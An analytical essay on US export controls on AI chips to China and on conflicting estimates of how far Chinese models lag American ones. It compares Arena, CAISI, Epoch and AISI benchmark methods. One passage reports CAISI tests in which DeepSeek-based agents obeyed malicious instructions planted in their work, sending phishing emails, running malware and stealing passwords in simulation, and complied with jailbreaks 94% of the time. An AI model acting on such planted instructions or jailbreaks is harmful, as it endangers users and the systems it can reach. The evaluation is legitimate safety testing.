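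The rule may be open to challenge in court. The bureau used to advise that selling computing power fell outside the export rules, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Officials now maintain that the 2023 rules already banned this kind of renting, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. Officials also disagreed about the new rule. The bureau announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to present its own regulation.

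Companies reacted within days. The Business Times cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

### The bills before Congress

Congress was meanwhile moving towards tighter controls, helped by a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. American officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump pressed for his return. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

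On 1 December, Huang acknowledged under questioning in the House that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, according to the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The episode is a reason to look harder at enforcement, but it has no bearing on how capable Chinese AI is or whether legal sales are wise.

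Two days later, the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a Bloomberg report:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips |
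| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chip-making tools, first through talks with allies and then by applying American rules abroad |

Lau and colleagues had described the Blackwell ban as permanent a few days earlier, so the sponsors may have shortened it. The negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the new one allows it with American permission.

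Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would turn his policy into law. A future president could not trade it away in a negotiation. The ban would still allow sales of the H200, which is one generation older. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December Congress had not voted on the final text.

### How large the compute gap is

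Tarun Chhabra heads national security at Anthropic and worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. In December 2025, he told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that probably a hundred times as many were made (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Multiplied together, these estimates mean that American-designed chips add about 400 times as much computing power each year as Chinese chips do.

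An estimate of one hundred American chips for every Chinese one is probably too high. Chan told Congress that Chinese chips had 41% of China's market in 2025. If both figures were right, all the foreign chips China bought would amount to about 1.4% of American output, which looks low for a country that had long been one of Nvidia's largest markets. Chhabra relied on officials' testimony from June 2025, and Chinese production has had time to grow since then.

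How much computing power each country has is a separate question, since China also owns many imported chips. The threshold in the remote-access rule gives a way to put the figures on one scale. If 750 H100s reach 12 million units, each counts for 16,000, which is a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The official Chinese total of 2,185 exaflops, if it also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, is then equal to about 2.2 million H100s:

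| Computing power | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold | 750 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 | 2,048 |
| Chips approved for Alibaba | 75,000 |
| All chips approved for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| China's official total, June 2026 | 2.2 million |
| All chips that companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |

This counts AMD's chips as H100s, though they are somewhat faster according to their specifications. The Chinese total includes chips scattered across underused data centres and presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

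Spending gives a rough estimate of how much computing power America is adding. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. Amodei's figures for DeepSeek's chips imply a price of about $20,000 each. If half the money went on chips at that price, the four companies would add the equivalent of 16 million H100s in one year, more than seven times China's total. They would actually get more, because newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, though some of it would go into data centres outside the United States. Lin Junyang's estimate that America has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China is therefore believable at the low end, but the high end makes sense only if he meant the power that leading labs can actually use.

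If all the approved H200s had been delivered, they would have raised China's total by 40%. That total nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so the increase would have been equal to about four months of growth at that rate. The full 3.4 million would have equalled most of a year's growth. The effect on individual companies could have been much greater. Alibaba's approval covered 75,000 chips, about 37 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

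### The case for selling

Huang and Sacks want American companies to sell to China because they think China is close. In the summer of 2025 Sacks put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones and Huawei's chips about two years behind Nvidia's. They argue that a ban gains the United States little if Chinese labs can build good models anyway and Huawei will soon catch up. A ban also gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set standards for the rest of the world, an argument Huang repeated to the House in December 2026. Other supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American chipmakers ahead.

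There is good evidence that losing access to Nvidia pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips, to Huawei's equivalent. Each company that switches finds and fixes faults in Huawei's software, which makes switching easier for the next one. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors now that it may lose its rented chips.

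But Huang's argument works only if Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia when Washington let them, and Beijing has made clear that it doesn't want them to. Its five-year plan and its draft plan for data centres both favour Chinese-made chips. These plans support what Chhabra told the senators, that the Communist Party would accept sales only until China could make everything itself. American sales might slow the move to Chinese chips but are unlikely to stop it.

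Huawei is also limited more by manufacturing capacity, which Chan calls China's main bottleneck, than by a lack of customers. If Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes, a bigger protected market won't give it many more chips to sell in the next year or two, though over a longer period it would help pay for new factories and better software. A Chinese lab could use an H200 as soon as it was installed. Selling chips to China therefore gives it computing power now in return for slower progress at Huawei later.

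Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if Washington can cut off the supply. It can stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting a chip to Moonshot, but it can't take back one that Alibaba has bought and installed in China. Renting therefore made some Chinese labs dependent on American technology in a way that sales would not have. Washington has now used that leverage, and Moonshot has approached Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that Washington can use it only once, as Chan warned.

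### The case for withholding

Amodei argued in January 2025 that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips. He thought China might smuggle tens of thousands but would find it very hard to smuggle millions. Well-enforced export controls could therefore, in his view, determine whether China built such systems at about the same time as the United States.

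Chhabra made a similar case, telling the senators that developing frontier AI takes energy, talent and computing power, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". He argued that this made chips and the tools for making them the most important factor Washington could control. He asked Washington to keep H200-class chips out of China, tighten the rules on chip-making equipment and close the remote-access loophole. Trump approved the H200 later that month, but the November 2026 rule and the MATCH Act follow much of the rest of Chhabra's advice.

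Chhabra thought equipment mattered even more than chips over time, because a factory with a full set of tools can keep producing for years. This also answers part of Huang's argument, since Huawei can't take full advantage of its protected market if it can't get the tools to expand. The controls on chips and on equipment depend on each other, because withholding chips while selling the machines to make them would give China the motive and the means to replace Nvidia.

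Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people inside Chinese labs. Liang and Lin both named resources or computing power as their main constraint, although both had reasons to ask for more. Sacks's own estimate also supports this view. If Chinese labs can come within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, they use chips very efficiently, and each additional chip would help them a lot.

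The weakness of the case for the controls is that it is hard to disprove. Chhabra said they had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI and asked where the United States would be without them, but he gave no estimate. When a Chinese lab releases a strong model, supporters of the controls can attribute it to old chips, smuggling, rented chips or distillation, and ask for stricter rules. These explanations may all be correct, but together they would fit almost any result. Supporters could make their case testable by predicting, for example, how far behind Chinese labs should be a year after the loophole closed.

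Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and with other buyers for chips. Chhabra described Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers as a sacrifice of near-term profit, which counts somewhat in the company's favour, but Anthropic would still benefit from weaker competitors.

The two sides disagree most about how much a delay is worth. If Huawei would match Nvidia within two years regardless of US policy, withholding chips would delay China by two years at most, and American companies might lose the Chinese market for good. That could still be worthwhile to someone who, like Amodei, expects those years to decide who has the most powerful AI. It would not be worthwhile to Sacks, who measures success by the share of the world using American technology.

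### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

Critics go further and argue that the controls made Chinese labs better. Jin and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence. They looked at forks, the copies programmers make of a software project to change it, around major American policy events. Forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around new export controls. They also found that Chinese research shifted towards making models cheaper to train and run after the 2022 controls.

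These findings fit the idea that scarcity changed what Chinese developers worked on, but they don't show that it improved their models. The extra forks amount to about one more per project every eight weeks, and copying a project is very different from training a frontier model. Other things also changed in the same period, including the release of much better open models, which would have encouraged Chinese developers to copy and adapt them anyway. Jin and colleagues describe the link as an association. Their evidence on research topics bears more directly on the claim, but it covers what people studied, not how well the research worked.

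Efficiency would also have to improve enough to make up for the missing chips. In January 2025 Bresnick estimated that the controls had cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%. A lab that lost 15% of its computing power would need to become about 18% more efficient, which a team under pressure might well manage, so the claim that the early controls backfired is plausible. A lab that lost half its computing power would have to become twice as efficient, and one that lost nine-tenths would have to become ten times as efficient. In each case the gains would have to come from savings the lab wouldn't have looked for without the controls.

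In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times larger. But it was still trying to finish GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. This suggests that Z.ai doesn't consider efficiency a full substitute for size.

### The delay before a control takes effect

Export controls work slowly because chips that a company already owns keep working for years and because new rules have repeatedly left gaps. The October 2022 controls allowed the H800 for a year, and the October 2023 controls left the status of rented chips unclear for another three years.

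The remote-access rule will also take time to have an effect. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expected the rule to have a major effect on pretraining, the long first stage that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. He expected American efforts against distillation to slow Chinese labs sooner, because those efforts affect the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks.

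Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times, citing a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, reported that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The person said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace K4 would come around January 2027, but the person thought it could slip to around the middle of that year.

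This is the best evidence yet that American controls can slow a leading Chinese lab, though it comes from an unnamed person describing a forecast. Moonshot had no obvious reason to spread the forecast, since it was considering a share listing and investors would not welcome news of delays. But the forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all access, and the company could still rent below the threshold or use a data centre that gets a licence. It has also been looking for more capacity in Europe, though the rule applies there too. A second person familiar with the matter said that safeguards against distillation had also slowed the company, so chip controls would not be the only cause if K4 were late.

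If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With a release every 12 months, that average rises to six months. Moonshot would therefore be about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. It would probably fall further behind than that, since a chip shortage would also make each model come out later than planned.

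The rule would affect other labs less. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei around its processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at the level of leading Western labs. If it can, Huang will have a stronger case that the controls mainly created a competitor. Chhabra will have the evidence his testimony lacked if Moonshot and the other labs slow down. A strong Chinese model in January 2027 would do little to settle the question, because its developers would have done most of the training before the rule took effect.

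## How far behind are Chinese models? The conflicting measurements of 2025 and 2026

Both sides of the chip debate rely on estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. In spring 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead. The same spring, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

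These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford measured how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, while CAISI measured how many difficult tasks each model could complete. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 that use a broad set of tests fall between about four and eight months. The lag tends to look shorter on public tests than on private ones.

### What Stanford's 2.7% measures

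Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took its figure from Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which turns users' votes between anonymous answers into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often users will prefer one to the other. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, so the chance that a user prefers the American model is:

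1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Users would therefore choose Claude in about 56% of comparisons and the Chinese model in about 44%.

The Stanford researchers got 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by 1,464. The result means as little as the Arena percentages that Abiri cites, because an Elo scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would make the same gap 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4%, but users would still prefer Claude 56% of the time.

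Percentages of this kind also make big differences look small. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%. With that lead, users would have preferred GPT-4 in about 73% of comparisons.

The ratings are more useful when converted into time. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of American progress. The data behind the "effectively closed" claim are therefore consistent with the lag of several months that most other researchers found.

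Arena is also a poor way to distinguish strong models. If both models answer an ordinary question well, users may choose on tone, and the votes will split almost evenly even if one model is much better at hard problems. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can adapt to the site, for example by testing several versions of a model there before releasing one. American and Chinese companies can both do this, so it isn't clear which way it biases the measured gap.

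The AI Index also reported that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which one passage says briefly surpassed the top American systems on Arena. But in the report's own figures for that month, R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1. That is close enough to call a tie, since users would have preferred o1 about 51% of the time.

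The Stanford researchers concluded that companies would now have to compete on cost, reliability and usefulness in particular fields. This makes sense for a business choosing a chatbot, since a 56–44 split in preferences may not justify paying much more. But that split is a poor basis for deciding whether Chinese models could match American ones at finding software flaws, which Arena's voters rarely test.

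### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI's exam-style method is called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is higher by 1.1, the chance rises to about 75%, or odds of three to one. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimated them as follows:

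1. It collected results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks covering five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. It found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the pattern of successes and failures. Each domain counted equally, as did each benchmark within a domain.
3. It converted the abilities to an Elo-like scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.
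4. It fitted one trend line to the best American models over time and another to the best Chinese ones. The American line reaches a given level about eight months earlier.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the true multiple is probably between 10 and 16.

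What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models look similar on easy tasks but very different on hard ones. This helps explain why Arena's users were nearly indifferent between the leading American and Chinese models while CAISI found a large gap.

The individual test results were also very uneven:

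| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
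| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 percentage points on the first three tests and by only 4 on the other six. The hacking and abstract puzzle domains had only one test each, so each of those tests counted for a fifth of the result. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could fairly call V4 Pro nearly level with GPT-5.5. However, the mathematics tests were too easy to distinguish the models well, since both got almost everything right.

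A single ability score also hides this unevenness, because a model that is strong in science and weak at hacking can get the same score as one that is average at everything. CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, in which tasks differ only in difficulty, because that version predicts results well.

CAISI's verdict on V4 Pro has good independent support. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V4 Pro scores 149.2, and GPT-5, which CAISI found similar to V4 Pro, scores 150.

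But V4 Pro may not have been the best Chinese model that month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days earlier, and Epoch gives it a score of 151, between the scores of two American models released in October and November 2025. That implies a lag of five to six and a half months. The margins of error for K2.6 and V4 Pro overlap, so K2.6's advantage is uncertain. Still, the eight-month estimate is for one model and one set of tests, and a different Chinese model could have made the gap look somewhat smaller.

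### Why DeepSeek's own figures implied two months

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then two months old. But on CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about V4 Pro because they chose different sets of tests. DeepSeek's report did not include the three tests on which the model did worst. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of misreporting its results, and it got the same score when it reran one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA Diamond.

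DeepSeek may have picked tests that favored its model, or trained the model heavily on the kinds of questions found in well-known tests. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. The larger gap on the private test fits the second explanation, although the two tests also use different tasks. However, V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which came from a public platform. It probably has a real weakness in long tasks with many steps, as well as some advantage on familiar questions.

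Others have measured V4 Pro differently. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb compared open-weight models with closed ones on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap recorded in that comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked only at cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks but did worse than one seven months older in a long simulated attack.

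| Tests used for V4 Pro | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| A long simulated cyberattack | More than 7 months |
| Five domains, including private tests | About 8 months |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the tests and how each group calculated the lag. A politician can cite the top of this table to argue that the race is close, or the bottom to argue that America has a comfortable lead.

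### Whether private tests are fairer

CAISI described two of its tests as held out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on the questions. PortBench is CAISI's own, and ARC-AGI-2 has a set of puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen. Chinese models generally look weaker on private tests like these. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a study by the people who run the programming benchmark WeirdML, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on nine public ones. The results were much the same for Chinese open-weight models alone from mid-2024 onward.

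The lag was measured on each benchmark at a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. At each threshold, the lag is the number of months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

The obvious explanation for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests. If so, the private figure is closer to the truth, and the gap on real work could be larger still. But the researchers also gave three reasons why private tests might exaggerate the gap:

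- Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's scores.
- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems.
- Testers send the ARC puzzles to American companies' own servers when they test closed models, so those companies could have seen the questions.

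The first objection doesn't apply well to CAISI's study of V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on cloud-based Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked for this kind of fault by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score. The third objection does apply to CAISI's ARC result, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. Outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI had promised a full description but had not published one when it released its findings. Until it does, people have to trust a government agency with an interest in the result.

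Anyone can check public tests, unlike private ones, but developers can also train on them. The best evidence is therefore a result that holds on both public and private tests. Chinese models trail on both, and the gap is about twice as large on the private ones.

### CAISI's studies of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 in 2025

CAISI had reached a similar verdict in September 2025, in the first evaluation it published under Trump's AI Action Plan. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The gap was much smaller on tests of knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, for example, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%.

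Much of that study was about safety and political content, which are separate from capability:

| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Hijacking: following malicious instructions planted in an agent's work | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to comply as American frontier models |
| Jailbreaking: answering overtly harmful requests after a common trick | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models |
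| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

In the hijacking tests, agents running on DeepSeek's model sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords, all in a simulated environment. These results give a company good reason to be careful about giving such a model access to its systems. They don't show that DeepSeek was far behind technically, because a lab can build a very capable model and put little effort into making it refuse harmful requests.

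Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick conflated these findings. His statement on the study called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

"Far behind" is fair for cybersecurity but not for general knowledge. The conclusion about danger also depends on the hijacking and jailbreaking results, because being behind doesn't make a model dangerous. Lutnick also generalizes to "foreign AI", although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company.

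Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0%, no better than V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI also thought the release showed growing depth in China's AI industry, since more Chinese companies were building leading models.

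Kimi's political answers depended on the language of the question. When CAISI asked in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, roughly as many as the most censored DeepSeek model. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American company testing the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model, but few people were using it at first. In its first month it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had in the same period, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. By contrast, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

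### Which models to compare on cost

CAISI's findings on cost changed between the two DeepSeek studies. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. In May 2026, it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven.

In 2026, CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. CAISI had excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding expensive models before comparing costs made it very unlikely that V4 Pro would turn out to be far cheaper.

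AISI chose its comparison model on ability alone and got a very different answer. It compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had done about as well on short cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, so Opus cost about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran V4 Pro through other providers.

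CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini is still defensible. The model's overall score was 749, close to V4 Pro's 800, so a customer satisfied with V4 Pro would have good reason to consider it. The comparison shows that an American company also sold a comparable model at a low price, but not how much a customer already paying for a large American model would save by switching.

### Epoch's seven months and four months

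Epoch AI has tracked the gap for longer than CAISI and publishes two easily confused figures. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. All the models at the frontier of its index in that period were American.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at the same level. It counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The longest gap, 14 months, comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

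This daily average includes the waiting time between Chinese releases, so estimates based only on release days will tend to be lower.

The second figure is the gap between open-weight and closed models, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often cite this figure as the lag between China and the United States.

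The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch's researchers re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those samples, even if its best estimate was still lower. If they had required a higher best estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

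Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8. It reports that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same index gives a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how one measures it.

Epoch's researchers thought four months was more likely to be too low than too high, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their most capable models.

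### Cybersecurity

AISI's researchers described the gap in cybersecurity as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before everyone has access to an open model with similar abilities.

In mid-2026, AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technical novice could do to those that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

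The higher figure comes mainly from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

AISI's researchers acknowledged that they had not tried especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. They also warned that their results did not predict how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances in April. CAISI reached a compatible view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

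In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws.

Epoch's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry then combined results from several cybersecurity benchmarks and found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Their estimate deserves more weight than the CyberGym result because it doesn't depend on one test. CyberGym still matters to anyone running software with known, unfixed flaws.

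### The newest estimates, and whether the gap is shrinking

The most recent figure is also one of the lowest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

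Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, whose index tends to give shorter lags than Epoch's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared the two indexes using the earlier Kimi K3. At release, K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's.

The difference comes partly from what the indexes contain. Tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and scaling01 considered it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Changes to the index can also alter a model's estimated lag even if the model stays the same. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Artificial Analysis had recently revised its method and that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on the added tests.

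Researchers also disagree about the trend:

| Evidence that the gap is shrinking | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|
| In cybersecurity it fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in mid-2026 | The lag of open models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since |
| Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 to 6 to match the first strong agents | Epoch's average for open models was three months up to October 2025 and four in early 2026 |

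The figures on reasoning models and agents come from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They concluded that the time halves with every era. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because there are only three eras and one of the two results for the latest era is six months.

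Their method also measures the lag from the first closed model of an era, even though closed models keep improving after that. Open models could match the first model of each era sooner while remaining just as far behind the newest one. Cloutier and colleagues doubted that benchmarks fully captured the difference between models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for their own work.

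R1 is an unusual starting point for judging the trend because it came out so soon after the first American reasoning models that almost any later gap looks large by comparison. China has caught up a great deal since GPT-4, which had a 14-month lead. Since early 2025 the lag has varied within a range of several months, with no clear trend across all the measures. Qian observes that people keep describing China as catching up, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put it behind. It would be more accurate to describe Chinese labs as keeping pace.

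### What a month's lag means

All these estimates compare models by release date, but companies often finish a model months before they release it. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave it to selected partners in April, and the public got a related model, Fable 5, only in June.

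To find out how far apart the labs are in what they can build, one would have to adjust for these delays:

lag in building = lag in release + American delay − Chinese delay

If a Chinese model comes out eight months after an equally good American one, but the American company held its model back for four months and the Chinese company for only one, the Chinese lab built its model 11 months later. The lag is eight months only if both companies waited equally long, and outsiders rarely know either delay. scaling01 thought more thorough safety testing by American labs might add about a month to the gap. Cloutier and colleagues replied to a similar argument that long delays are nothing new, citing GPT-4, and so can't easily explain why the gap appeared to shrink.

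The usual measure of the lag is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. A new American model far ahead of all others, released or not, doesn't change that figure, but it does change how long Chinese labs will need to reach the current frontier. Anyone judging how long an American advantage will last needs to know the time to reach the frontier.

scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3. Looking backward, it was about five months behind. Looking forward, Chinese labs would need nearly nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview if Moonshot or Z.ai kept up its recent pace, or 11 months on the overall Chinese trend. These forecasts are much less certain, since they extend past trends and rely on a converted score for Mythos Preview. Still, someone who heard "five months" and expected China to have an equivalent of Mythos by September would have misunderstood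 the figure.

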